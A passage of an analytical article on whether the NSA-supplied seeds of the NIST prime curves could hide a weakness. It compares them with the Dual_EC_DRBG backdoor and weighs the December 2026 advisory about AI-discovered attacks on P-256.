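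The reconstruction also doesn't establish who did the work. Cook writes of Solinas that "we now know he used a date", but a clock reading doesn't identify who started the program. The claims that Solinas supplied the seeds and Reiter wrote the code still rest on what people have said and, for Solinas's part, on written confirmation that Weis obtained. Nobody has offered a competing account.

### The missing program and the agencies' silence

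The NSA's original program has not surfaced, and Solinas and his colleagues had found no archives from the time. The programs now in circulation, including Anthropic's Python code, are modern reconstructions. Anthropic's code also regenerates the six traced base points.

The program's source code would probably show why it skipped usable candidates, how it picked the later base points and whether it halved the clock. The code might also explain B-163, if the same program made that curve. But it wouldn't show how many times somebody ran the program. Investigators would need logs, notebooks or discarded output from 1997 and 1998 to find that out, and such records would be the best direct evidence of whether anyone had been searching for a particular result.

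As of early December 2026, neither the NSA nor NIST appears to have commented publicly on the reconstruction. In its most relevant earlier statement, from 2019, NIST said it was "not aware of any vulnerabilities to attacks on these curves" if people implemented and used them correctly, as quoted by Bernstein and Lange. They compare this with a 1992 statement in which the NSA said much the same about DSA and DES. Both statements offer assurances about security without explaining where any constants came from. NIST's statement also predates the official warnings of December 2026.

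Weis's freedom-of-information requests to NIST and the NSA haven't supplied the missing information. NIST replied that it had no documents, which is believable if the NSA supplied finished seeds, because the program and its records would then have stayed at the NSA. A new request to the NSA could name the days the program ran, the two engineers and the FreeLIP library, giving archivists much more specific details to search for.

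## How does the case compare with Dual_EC_DRBG?

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST adopted as a standard in 2006. Its constants are two published points on an elliptic curve, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's output. Nobody has found a comparable secret in the NIST prime curves. People linked the two cases in 2013 because the NSA had supplied both sets of constants without explaining them.

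### Two points and a secret number

Encryption software needs random numbers. Like lrand48, Dual_EC_DRBG produces them from an internal state, and anyone who learns that state can compute all later output. When a browser and a website set up a secure connection, they exchange some of the generator's output in plain text, then draw secret keys from the same generator. Outsiders therefore must not be able to work out the generator's state from its output.

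Dual_EC_DRBG does its arithmetic on a NIST prime curve, such as P-256, using two fixed points P and Q. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who co-wrote the standard, summarised it in a set of slides from December 2013 (Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*). With s as the state, each round on P-256 has two steps:

1. Compute the point sQ, take its x-coordinate, drop the first 16 bits and output the other 240.
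2. Compute the point sP and keep its x-coordinate as the new s.

Finding the state s from sQ means solving the discrete logarithm problem, but somebody who knows a number e for which P = eQ doesn't need to find s. They can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by e. Since e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP, the result gives the next state, and with it all later output.

The 17-point curve y² = x³ − 3x + 1 (mod 11) is small enough to work through the attack by hand. This example takes Q = (0, 1) and P = (6, 10), so e is 3, and ignores the dropped bits. If the state is 2, the generator computes 2Q = (5, 1) and outputs 5. An eavesdropper who sees the 5 knows the point was (5, 1) or (5, 10). Multiplying either one by 3 gives a point with x-coordinate 8, so the new state is 8. The eavesdropper then computes 8Q = (2, 5) and knows the next output will be 2.

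On P-256 the eavesdropper also has to guess the 16 missing bits, which takes at most 65,536 attempts. About half of the guesses don't correspond to any point on the curve, and the eavesdropper can find the right one among the rest by checking them against a little more output. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* (2007), tested this with a Q of their own, and 32 bytes of output were enough every time.

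The number e must exist, because every point on P-256 is a multiple of every other, but that doesn't mean anybody knows it. An outsider would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to compute e from P and Q. Whoever chooses the points can learn e much more easily, by picking it first and then publishing a Q that fits. Shumow and Ferguson, who both worked at Microsoft, said explicitly that they weren't accusing NIST of planting a backdoor and that they didn't know whether the designer had e.

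### How it became a standard

In 2003, the NSA contributed the generator to X9.82, a random number standard that the X9 banking committee was writing. Don Johnson presented it publicly at a NIST workshop in July 2004. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email exchange from that October in which Kelsey asked Johnson where Q came from. Johnson answered that P was the curve's usual base point and that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". Anyone who had kept that private key could work out e from it.

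Johnson added that Q could instead have been generated in the same way as a standard base point, but that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea and he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey said in 2014 that he hadn't understood at the time why this mattered.

Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone of Certicom, a Canadian elliptic curve company, had found the trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG by January 2005, when the company filed a patent application covering ways to exploit and prevent it. Kelsey says that Ferguson told the X9 committee about the problem the same year. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to remain eligible for federal certification.

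NIST compromised by adding instructions for users who wanted to generate their own points. But the standard recommended against this, and products that used their own points couldn't get the certification that federal buyers required. According to Kelsey, NIST didn't know of anyone who had used the option.

The generator's output also wasn't quite random, a flaw that had nothing to do with secrets. Mui, Tang and Walsh (2025), in *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator*, describe a 2006 experiment in which two Dutch researchers told its output from truly random bits with 54.9% accuracy, after 2.5 hours on an ordinary computer. That is only slightly better than guessing, but nobody should be able to beat guessing at all. Dropping many more bits from each output would have removed the bias and, as people realised later, made the trapdoor impractical. The NSA said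 the fix wasn't needed, and NIST accepted this and published the standard in June 2006.

The international standards body ISO had already adopted Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005. An earlier ISO draft without it had won approval from 19 of the 24 voting countries. The United States objected to the whole draft and offered a 153-page replacement that included the generator.

Shumow and Ferguson gave their public warning at a conference in August 2007. In an article that November called *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, Schneier told readers not to use the generator under any circumstances. NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers, and that it wasn't withdrawing the algorithm. Most academic cryptographers then considered the matter closed, reasoning that nobody sensible would choose a generator that was slow, biased and open to a backdoor.

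### Snowden, RSA Security and the withdrawal

On 5 September 2013 the New York Times, the Guardian and ProPublica used Snowden's documents to report on the NSA's SIGINT Enabling Project, which cost about $250 million a year. The Times wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness that the two Microsoft researchers found in 2007. It quoted the agency as privately calling its effort to get the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". Benton's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*, a digest of a news story, quotes a statement in the leaked documents that the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard.

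NIST reacted within days. In a bulletin that month, NIST (2013) strongly recommended that people stop using the generator, and acknowledged that the standard hadn't described where the default points came from. On 21 April 2014, NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG from its draft standard, citing both its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence. A 2015 revision made the removal final.

More than 50 certified products or software libraries included Dual_EC_DRBG, and it was the default generator in BSAFE, a widely used library from the company RSA Security. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made it the default. Two months later RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said that the company's encryption customers were increasingly federal agencies and their suppliers, and that the default had helped the company meet government certification requirements.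 This was awkward for RSA Security because it was built on the RSA system, whose supporters had once accused the NSA of putting a backdoor in DSA.

Richard George, technical director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate from 2003 to 2011, gave an innocent explanation in a May 2014 talk. He said the NSA wanted the generator in the standard for its own use, and that he had assured NIST nobody else would choose something so ugly and slow. He also said he had challenged critics to generate their own points and recover real data with them, and that no one had done it.

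Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues (2014) had demonstrated such an attack a month earlier, in *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations*. They replaced the standard points in several libraries with points whose secret number they knew, then attacked secure web connections. On a small computing cluster, the attack took under three seconds against the C version of BSAFE, about an hour against the Java version, and one to three hours against Microsoft's library. OpenSSL's certified version was safe only because a bug stopped it from running with Dual_EC_DRBG switched on.

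Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's director of research, wrote in the February 2015 issue of the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that the NSA should have stopped supporting the algorithm as soon as researchers discovered the potential for a trapdoor, and called its failure to do so "regrettable". He expressed regret only for supporting the generator after 2007, though Le Monde treated the article as an admission that the NSA had planted a backdoor. The mathematician Peter Woit notes in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II* that, according to an NSA spokesperson, Wertheimer had retired the previous autumn, before submitting the article. Woit wondered why Wertheimer could write openly about how the Taliban communicated but couldn't say whether the points had a backdoor.

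### Juniper's firewalls

In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the software on its NetScreen firewalls. One of the changes could let an attacker decrypt traffic on virtual private networks, the encrypted links that organisations use to connect offices and staff.

ScreenOS had included Dual_EC_DRBG since 2008. Juniper used its own Q instead of the NSA's, although NIST believed nobody had done so. Juniper also meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the trapdoor. Researchers including Checkoway and Matthew Green compared versions of the software and found that a programming error skipped the second generator and exposed the raw output. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with a different one. Whoever knew the secret number behind the new Q could read recorded traffic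 from firewalls running the altered software.

The intruder only had to change one constant, Q, because the software already contained everything else a backdoor needed. This didn't require knowing the NSA's secret or inventing a new attack. The change was also very hard to notice, since one valid Q looks as random as another.

In the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review that NIST ordered after the Snowden reports, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote that every suspected NSA trapdoor in NIST's standards would also make users less secure against criminals and foreign intelligence services. He was rejecting a claim that the NSA's defenders sometimes make, that a backdoor only the agency can use leaves everyone else as safe as before. The Juniper incident showed one way Dual_EC_DRBG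 could make users less secure against other attackers in practice, though this is not obvious from the mathematics alone, because outsiders couldn't compute e.

### What the record proves

The trapdoor is a mathematical fact, and NIST has acknowledged that the points came from the generator's designers at the NSA. The 2004 email shows that at least one participant believed the NSA had ruled out a safer way of generating Q. Under the standard, a product lost its certification if it replaced the points.

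Other parts of the Dual_EC_DRBG case rest on news reports. The Times described the classified memos and quoted a few words from them. Reuters reported the $10 million payment. Coviello later explained why RSA had chosen the generator, but he did not describe a contract involving such a payment.

The claim that the NSA kept e and used it to read people's messages is an inference. Nobody outside the agency has produced e. Anyone who had it could prove that they did by publishing it, since checking that eQ equals P takes a fraction of a second.

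The experts who reviewed the affair for NIST disagreed about how strongly to suspect the NSA. Felten thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Steve Lipner, a security manager at Microsoft, saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by NIST or the NSA in what NIST had told the reviewers, though he severely criticised the process. Cook states as fact that the NSA inserted a backdoor.

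Felten's wording fits the evidence best. George's account explains why the NSA might have wanted an odd generator in the standard, and a wish to protect existing devices might explain the certification rule. Neither explains why the agency would forbid Johnson to discuss a harmless way of producing Q. That and the leaked memos make an innocent explanation hard to believe, even though the decisive evidence, the number itself, is missing.

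### The two cases side by side

| | Dual_EC_DRBG | NIST prime curves |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone found a mechanism for a backdoor? | Yes, and researchers have demonstrated it using points of their own | No weakness that depends on the choice of seed |
| What secret would the NSA need? | One number, e | A way to break some ordinary-looking curves that outsiders have missed |
| How freely could the designer choose the constants? | Q could be almost any of about 2²⁵⁶ points | Barely 30 bits of freedom, by Valsorda's count |
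| Has anyone reproduced their origin? | No, apart from P being the curve's base point | Yes, for all five seeds |
| Is there documentary evidence of intent? | Yes, in leaked memos as the Times described them | None that anyone has published |
| Could users replace the constants? | Yes, but at the cost of federal certification | Yes in principle, but people communicating with each other need the same curve |

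To rig Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA needed only to write down a number before publishing Q, which any competent student of the subject could do. But to rig a curve, it would have needed a major mathematical discovery. Felten pointed out that a researcher working for somebody else could make the same discovery and use the backdoor too.

Hashing a seed would also have protected Dual_EC_DRBG better than it protected the curves. The X9.62 procedure left the curves open to seed searching. Certicom's patent application proposed deriving Q from a hashed seed in much the same way, and this would have prevented a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG even if the seed was unexplained. Hashing gives a point whose e nobody knows, and trying more seeds only gives more such points. To hit a point with a known e, a designer would need a match among roughly 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

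NIST therefore had an easy and effective fix. The standard required users who made their own points to generate them verifiably at random, but it didn't apply this requirement to the NSA's points. Felten suggested that NIST could have held a public ceremony to choose new points.

Users of Dual_EC_DRBG also had less reason to share the same constants. Two people can't agree on a key if they use different curves, so a standard curve has a practical purpose. A random number generator runs inside one machine, and nobody else needs to know which points it uses. Shumow and Ferguson recommended a new random Q for every copy of the generator. The rule that discouraged this had no equivalent technical justification, which makes it more suspicious than NIST's decision to publish a short list of curves.

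NIST made a similar mistake in both cases by trusting the NSA when it could have asked for proof. A NIST staff member told the 2014 reviewers that the agency had asked itself whether it thought Dual_EC_DRBG had a trapdoor, when the better question was, "Should we include an algorithm in our standards that could have a trapdoor?" In its presentation on the curves, NIST couldn't say how many seeds the NSA had tried. The reconstruction has since provided part of the answer.

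### What the reconstruction leaves untouched

Knowing where the seeds came from doesn't rule out a trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The seed for P-256 doesn't affect the point Q, which somebody chose years later. A designer can put a trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG using a curve with no weakness, and would want such a curve, because a weak one might let outsiders calculate the secret e.

Finding the origin of Q would not necessarily be reassuring either. If Q turned out to come from a hashed phrase, that would be strong evidence against a trapdoor. But if the NSA computed Q from a secret number, as Johnson's email suggests, discovering how it did so could reveal that number and let anyone use the trapdoor. Learning the clock readings behind the curve seeds carries no comparable risk.

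Choosing one set of constants innocently also doesn't show that the NSA chose its others innocently. The agency's record is mixed even within a single standard, DES. It strengthened the cipher's internal tables but also argued for a shorter key of 56 bits, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. Lipner notes that the shorter key suited the hardware of the 1970s, but Felten knew of no technical justification for it and thought it might be an early sign of the NSA's mixed motives.

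The same goes for the 2006 random number standard. Besides Dual_EC_DRBG, the NSA contributed Hash_DRBG, a generator based on hash functions, which NIST kept when it removed Dual_EC_DRBG. People had to judge each design by whether its constants could hide a backdoor and how well its designer could explain where they came from.

The two cases have one person in common, Jerome Solinas, who supplied the curve seeds. In 2009 he co-wrote a proposal to let secure web connections exchange additional data. Bernstein and colleagues list it among four proposals that would have made a Dual_EC_DRBG trapdoor easier to use by exposing more of a generator's output. None of the four became a standard. The 2009 proposal doesn't show that Solinas knew of a trapdoor, and it has no bearing on a program that somebody ran in 1997.

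### Why it was weak evidence about the curves

The simplest reason is timing. The NSA made the seeds for the NIST prime curves in 1997 and 1998, and it brought Dual_EC_DRBG to the X9 committee in 2003. The leaked documents concern Dual_EC_DRBG and a programme running in the years before 2013. An agency's behaviour in one decade is only weak evidence of its behaviour in the previous one, particularly if its priorities changed in between.

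Koblitz and Menezes relied on such a change when they attributed the curves to the NSA's defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair weakens that part of their argument because it shows that the directorate's involvement did not guarantee a sound design. George, who worked for the directorate, said he had asked NIST to put the generator in the standard.

The Dual_EC_DRBG affair suggests that the NSA would rig a public standard if it could, but rigging a curve also required the agency to know of a suitable weakness by 1997. If you think there was a one in a hundred chance that it did, the chance of a rigged curve can't be higher than that, even if Dual_EC_DRBG convinces you that the NSA would certainly have exploited such a weakness. The generator's trapdoor doesn't suggest unusual mathematical knowledge, because it uses only the ordinary rules for multiplying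 points. *Dual EC DRBG*, an archived encyclopedia article, traces the underlying idea to academic research from 1997.

Outsiders also noticed the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG quickly. At least two groups had found the trapdoor before NIST published the standard, and others had found the bias. People had been studying the NIST curves for far longer without finding a weakness linked to their seeds.

The reviewers in 2014 had reason to treat the two cases differently, and Felten did. He concluded that Dual_EC_DRBG probably contained a trapdoor, but said the curves raised "unanswered questions" and that there was no evidence the NSA secretly knew of weak ones. He still wanted NIST to generate new curves in public. Woit reports in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS* that Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA and another of the reviewers, recommended changing the ECDSA standard because nobody had explained the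 choice of curves.

Johnson's account of how Q was chosen counts slightly in favour of P-256. According to him, the NSA blocked the idea of generating Q openly at random. If the agency had been able to solve discrete logarithms on P-256 in 2004, it could have let NIST generate Q that way and then calculated e from the two published points. That single calculation would have given it access to every copy of the generator using those points on P-256, and the standard would have looked trustworthy. So if the NSA blocked the idea to protect a trapdoor, it probably couldn't break P-256 at the time. This inference relies on a guess about motive, and the officials who handled the generator may not have known everything their colleagues could do. It also doesn't show what the agency learned after 2004.

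## Could the curves be weak for reasons unrelated to the seeds?

Yes. A weakness shared by all curves of a certain size would affect P-256 no matter how the NSA picked its seed. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could solve discrete logarithms on any elliptic curve in ordinary use. As far as the public knows, nobody has built one. In December 2026 the US government warned of undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. Several cryptographers think those discoveries make 256-bit curves easier to break with ordinary computers.

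The warning also revived the question of why, in 2015, the NSA removed P-256 from its list of approved algorithms and advised suppliers who hadn't yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much money on doing so.

### The policy change of 2015

Until then the NSA had been a powerful supporter of elliptic curves. *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* describes a standards meeting in December 1995 at which supporters of RSA were casting doubt on the new method. The NSA's representative, who normally said very little, left to make a phone call, then came back and announced that the agency considered elliptic curves secure enough for all US government agencies, including the Federal Reserve. In 2003 the NSA paid Certicom $25 million to license 26 patents.

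Its published list of approved algorithms, Suite B, changed as follows.

| Year | Elliptic curves approved | RSA approved |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | P-256 and P-384 | None |
| 2010 | P-256 and P-384 | 2,048-bit keys, during the transition to elliptic curves |
| 2015 | P-384 | Keys of at least 3,072 bits |

The NSA announced the last change in August 2015, together with a plan to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said elliptic curves were "not the long term solution many once hoped" they would be. Matthew Green, in *A riddle wrapped in a curve* (2015), called the reversal one of the great mysteries of the year.

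Oddly, the NSA dropped P-256 but kept 3,072-bit RSA, which is usually rated at the same strength, 128 bits.

Koblitz and Menezes went through the possible explanations. The NSA itself cited progress in quantum computing research. That is a good reason to plan for new algorithms, but it doesn't obviously explain why suppliers should stay with RSA in the meantime, since a quantum computer would break RSA too. One answer is that breaking a 3,072-bit RSA key would take a larger quantum computer than breaking a 256-bit or even 384-bit curve. The agency might also have been thinking mainly of government users, who would otherwise have to pay for two upgrades in a row. Or it might have wanted some political distance from elliptic curves after the Snowden disclosures.

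They also thought it unlikely that the NSA had a secret method of breaking elliptic curves in general. If the agency had found an efficient one in the early 1990s, they wrote, "it strains credulity" that nobody outside had thought of it since. This is a reasonable argument about the early 1990s, when the NSA started promoting elliptic curves, but it is much weaker for a discovery made shortly before 2015, because outsiders would have had little time to repeat it.

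A participant in a Let's Encrypt forum thread, *Why is the NSA deprecating p256 ECDHE?*, offered a more ordinary explanation. Government systems stay in service for a long time, so the NSA may have wanted longer keys now to avoid another upgrade in five or ten years. That explains the choice of P-384 but not the lower standard applied to RSA, which may also have a practical reason. An RSA key as strong as P-384 would need 7,680 bits and be very slow, and the NSA said it had readmitted RSA because old equipment was lasting longer than expected.

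### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but didn't name the systems. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the *Financial Times* had named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies behind the discoveries. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about whether P-256 was at risk.

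In a second, calmer statement, the NSA, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials did not say anyone had broken current encryption.

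*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in *The Register* that British officials had confirmed the existence of a previously undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat". Taken literally, this rules out an attack that a few rich governments could already carry out, which the American sentence leaves open because such a threat would be immediate without being widespread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also kept to its existing timetable, under which organisations with sensitive data or critical systems should finish their most important work by the start of 2031.

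Eight companies then published a joint statement supporting the American guidance: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote separately that he had attended a briefing and couldn't give all the details. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

Some early coverage connected the warning with separate work that Anthropic had published earlier that week on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main post-quantum standards for key agreement and signatures. Otto reports that the company saw no practical break but was somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. That work can hardly be what alarmed the NSA, because the agency responded by telling people to adopt these same standards faster.

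The first large practical change came from Google. On 3 December, it announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities, the organisations that sign websites' certificates. Visitors to a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Sites may keep their own P-256 keys for now, though Google strongly encourages owners to replace them.

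Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said it was also moving away from P-256 certificates but gave no date. The change affects many sites. A security executive told Reuters, citing figures from a certificate search engine, that just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key.

### Does the warning concern P-256?

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded within hours that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He meant both P-256 and Curve25519. His main evidence was a list of algorithms that the NSA wanted organisations to look for in their systems. The list included "elliptic curves other than P-384 or P-521", which covers P-256; EdDSA, a type of signature that usually runs on a form of Curve25519; and pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of about the same size. It did not include RSA.

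He also inferred that the discovery was a classical attack, one that runs on ordinary computers. A better quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only if somebody were close to building a machine that could run it, and the NSA hadn't reported any such progress.

Ryan Hurst, who founded Google's certificate authority, read the same list with less confidence. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he pointed out that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would have expected the same choices in this advisory with or without a new attack. He suspected a simpler motive, which was that AI was getting better at mathematics and the government knew how slowly it replaced its own systems. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) summarises a similar objection from Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant, that the NSA had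 dropped P-256 a decade earlier, so its absence from the list was weak evidence of a new break.

The doubters are right that the list describes whatever the NSA hasn't approved. P-256 has been unapproved since 2015, and the agency never approved Curve25519 for this purpose.

The treatment of RSA is better evidence. The NSA's advisory allows 2,048-bit RSA keys where older equipment needs them, and Google's new rule doesn't exclude them. Those keys are usually rated at only 112 bits of strength, less than P-256. Anyone who only wanted to raise the minimum strength would have started with RSA. Old RSA keys may be harder to remove because more systems depend on them, but that doesn't explain the sudden effort to remove P-256.

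Google will also have a lot of that work to do itself. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted 340 certificate authority certificates that use P-256 keys and that Chrome trusts. About 23% of the web's unexpired certificates depend on one of them, close to Google's own figure of 25%. Google's certificate authority accounts for 15.2 of those 23 percentage points, more than all the others combined, and all nine of its elliptic curve issuing certificates use P-256. Google allowed three and a half months for the work, starting at a time of year when most operations teams avoid making changes.

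Two days after expressing his doubts, Hurst wrote that Chrome's rule "backs Filippo". He also reported that Mozilla had described a significant advance in the classical cryptanalysis of at least one widely used public-key system. But Mozilla told Reuters it had no inside information about the discoveries, so its description is weaker evidence than it seems.

Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, first read the advisory much as Valsorda had. He then added that a source he considered reliable had told him of a break in P-256, though he didn't know the details. He warned that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real target. Kobeissi told Reuters that the browser makers' actions didn't indicate they believed in "a practical break of P-256 today".

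Given this evidence, somebody has probably found an attack on P-256 that takes fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps. How many fewer is unknown, and as of 5 December 2026 nobody had published a paper or officially named the affected systems.

### The comparison with Curve25519

Whether the discovery has anything to do with the seeds depends on which curves it affects. The NSA had no part in choosing the constants of Curve25519, which Bernstein published in 2006 with the equation y² = x³ + 486662x² + x and the prime 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The number 486662 is the smallest that met the tests he had set out.

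| | P-256 | P-384 | Curve25519 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the distinguishing constant? | NSA | NSA | Bernstein |
| How did they get it? | By hashing output from lrand48 | By hashing output from lrand48 | By taking the smallest value that passed his tests |
| Steps for the best published general attack | About 2¹²⁸ | About 2¹⁹² | About 2¹²⁶ |
| On the NSA's approved list since 2015? | No | Yes | No |

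If Valsorda is right and the same discovery weakens both P-256 and Curve25519, the weakness can't come from the NSA's seeds, because Curve25519 has no seed and nobody at the NSA could have influenced its constants. The two curves also use different primes and different forms of equation, but they are similar in size. The NSA's advice seems to be based on size, since the agency still accepts P-384, whose seed came from the same program two weeks after P-256's.

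The evidence about Curve25519 is the weak point in this inference. Nearly all the evidence of a new discovery points to P-256 specifically. Chrome's rule couldn't have singled out Curve25519, because the browsers' rules for public certificates have long allowed only RSA and the NIST curves. Google recommends a method of key agreement that includes Curve25519, but it combines the curve with ML-KEM, so an attacker would have to break both. According to int08h, one anonymous source named Curve25519 as well as P-256. Schneier's source said that "other things are safe (for now)", without saying whether those things included Curve25519.

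An attack that worked on P-256 but not on Curve25519 wouldn't show that the NSA rigged the seed, because the weakness could depend on the P-256 prime or on some other feature unrelated to b. The seeds would be relevant only if the attack worked on P-256 and failed on most other curves with the same prime and general form.

Once somebody publishes the attack method, outsiders can test this by generating a few thousand new curves over the P-256 prime, each with a random b and a prime order, and checking whether the attack is as effective on them. They can also try it on the usable curve from candidate 876, which the NSA's program passed over on the way to P-256. If the new curves are just as weak, the choice of seed made no difference, but if P-256 is weak and nearly all of them are strong, the old suspicion will return much stronger than before.

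In October, Valsorda recommended the NIST curves over Curve25519, partly because of the reconstruction. In December, he urged people to replace both P-256 and Curve25519 with post-quantum methods, using P-384 or RSA as a stopgap for signatures where necessary. The recommendations are consistent, because the reconstruction removed a reason to prefer Curve25519 to P-256, and the new advisory, as he reads it, gives a reason to leave both. If he is right, anyone who had moved from P-256 to Curve25519 out of distrust for the NSA gained no protection from the new attack.

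### Did the NSA already know?

According to Wang, the NSA had an attack on 256-bit curves by 2015 and kept it secret because it was useful for surveillance. In this account, the AI companies have since rediscovered the attack, AI has made the secret impossible to keep, and the danger to American systems has come to outweigh the benefit for surveillance. Wang reports that Menezes agrees. If so, Menezes has become more suspicious since 2015, when he and Koblitz doubted that the NSA could break elliptic curves.

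Wang's best evidence is the policy change. A secret attack that was feasible against 256-bit curves but not against 384-bit ones would explain why the NSA dropped P-256, kept P-384 and allowed RSA again at 128 bits of strength. It would also explain the advice to suppliers. He finds the official explanation unconvincing because no quantum computer in 2015 was close to being able to break either system.

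That last objection is weaker than he suggests. The NSA has to plan for equipment that may run for decades and secrets that must be kept even longer, and an enemy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. So a quantum computer could affect what the agency bought in 2015 even if it was still far off. Wang himself says experts estimate that breaking elliptic curves would take a smaller quantum computer than breaking RSA.

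He also asks how the NSA could be sure that a surprise attack on P-256 wouldn't soon improve enough to threaten P-384. The agency doesn't seem to have claimed to be sure. It told organisations to move to post-quantum methods and to use the strongest approved older ones only where they had to. The companies that made the discoveries could also have told it how much harder the attack gets as the curve grows, so the NSA could have given this advice without years of private knowledge.

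Wang makes a similar argument about Chrome. He thinks switching from P-256 to RSA would cost certificate authorities the same as switching to P-384, so Google must have had some reason for confidence in P-384. But Google's rule allows either RSA or P-384. RSA signatures are also several times longer, which slows connections. Hurst says Google's certificate authority chose P-256 because its signatures were smaller and quicker to check.

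The NSA also long resisted hybrids, which combine an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method so that one still protects the data if the other fails. Wang thinks the agency may have seen no point in keeping an elliptic curve it knew to be weak. The NSA's stated reason was that hybrids added complexity. In its December advisory it accepted them for organisations that need them, and Valsorda thinks this makes the stated reason more believable, because the agency was willing to give up simplicity once speed mattered more. But an agency hiding a weakness could have behaved the same way, so the NSA's position on hybrids is poor evidence for either side.

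One of his supporting facts is also only partly right. He writes that NIST never carried out its 2017 plan to standardise Curve25519 for government use, but in 2023 NIST did approve Ed25519, the signature system based on that curve. If the NSA was quietly steering the government away from 256-bit curves, it didn't stop NIST from approving a new one.

The conjecture is possible, and it avoids some of Koblitz and Menezes's objections to the idea that the agency promoted a system it knew to be weak. The NSA could have approved P-256 in good faith in 2005, learned of an attack a few years later, and withdrawn its approval for the systems it cared about most. The agency's refusal in 2004 to let NIST openly generate Q for Dual_EC_DRBG suggests that it couldn't break P-256 then, which would fit this order of events. But everything Wang cites has at least one ordinary explanation, and nobody has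 produced a document or a former employee to confirm the story.

Even if he is right, knowledge gained after 2004 couldn't have influenced a program that somebody ran in 1997.

### How much was forty years of scrutiny worth?

Much of the case against a rigged seed has relied on outsiders studying elliptic curves for decades without finding a large weak class. A discovery in 2026 makes that record less reassuring, whether the discovery concerns one curve or all of them. If specialists could miss an important weakness in 256-bit curves from the 1980s until AI systems found it, they could have missed others too.

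Suppose you initially thought there was a 10% chance that the curves had a hidden weakness, and a 95% chance that specialists would have found it by now if it existed. Their failure to find one should have reduced your 10% to about 0.6%. If you now think they had only a 50% chance of finding it, the same failure should have reduced your 10% only to about 5%.

That increase doesn't fully carry over to the theory of a rigged seed, which also requires the NSA to have found the weakness by 1997. Outsiders are more likely to have missed a weakness that is harder to find, but the NSA is also less likely to have found it within about eleven years of the invention of elliptic curve cryptography.

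Suppose the NSA was as good at finding such a weakness as everyone else combined, so that each side had the same fixed chance of finding it in any given year. If that chance was 10%, the NSA would probably have found it by 1997, but outsiders would almost certainly have found it by 2026, and the probability that the NSA succeeded and outsiders failed is about 1%. If the annual chance was 0.5%, outsiders could easily have missed the weakness for forty years, but the NSA would probably have missed it in its eleven, and the same probability is about 4%. The probability peaks at only about 9%, when the annual chance is a little over 2%. These figures assume that such a weakness exists and is common enough for the designer to find among the billion or so curves that the reconstruction allows.

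The model is crude, and someone who thinks the NSA of the 1990s was far ahead of all outside researchers will get a higher number. But it shows why a discovery by AI in 2026 is much better evidence that experts can overlook something than that one group of experts had noticed it.

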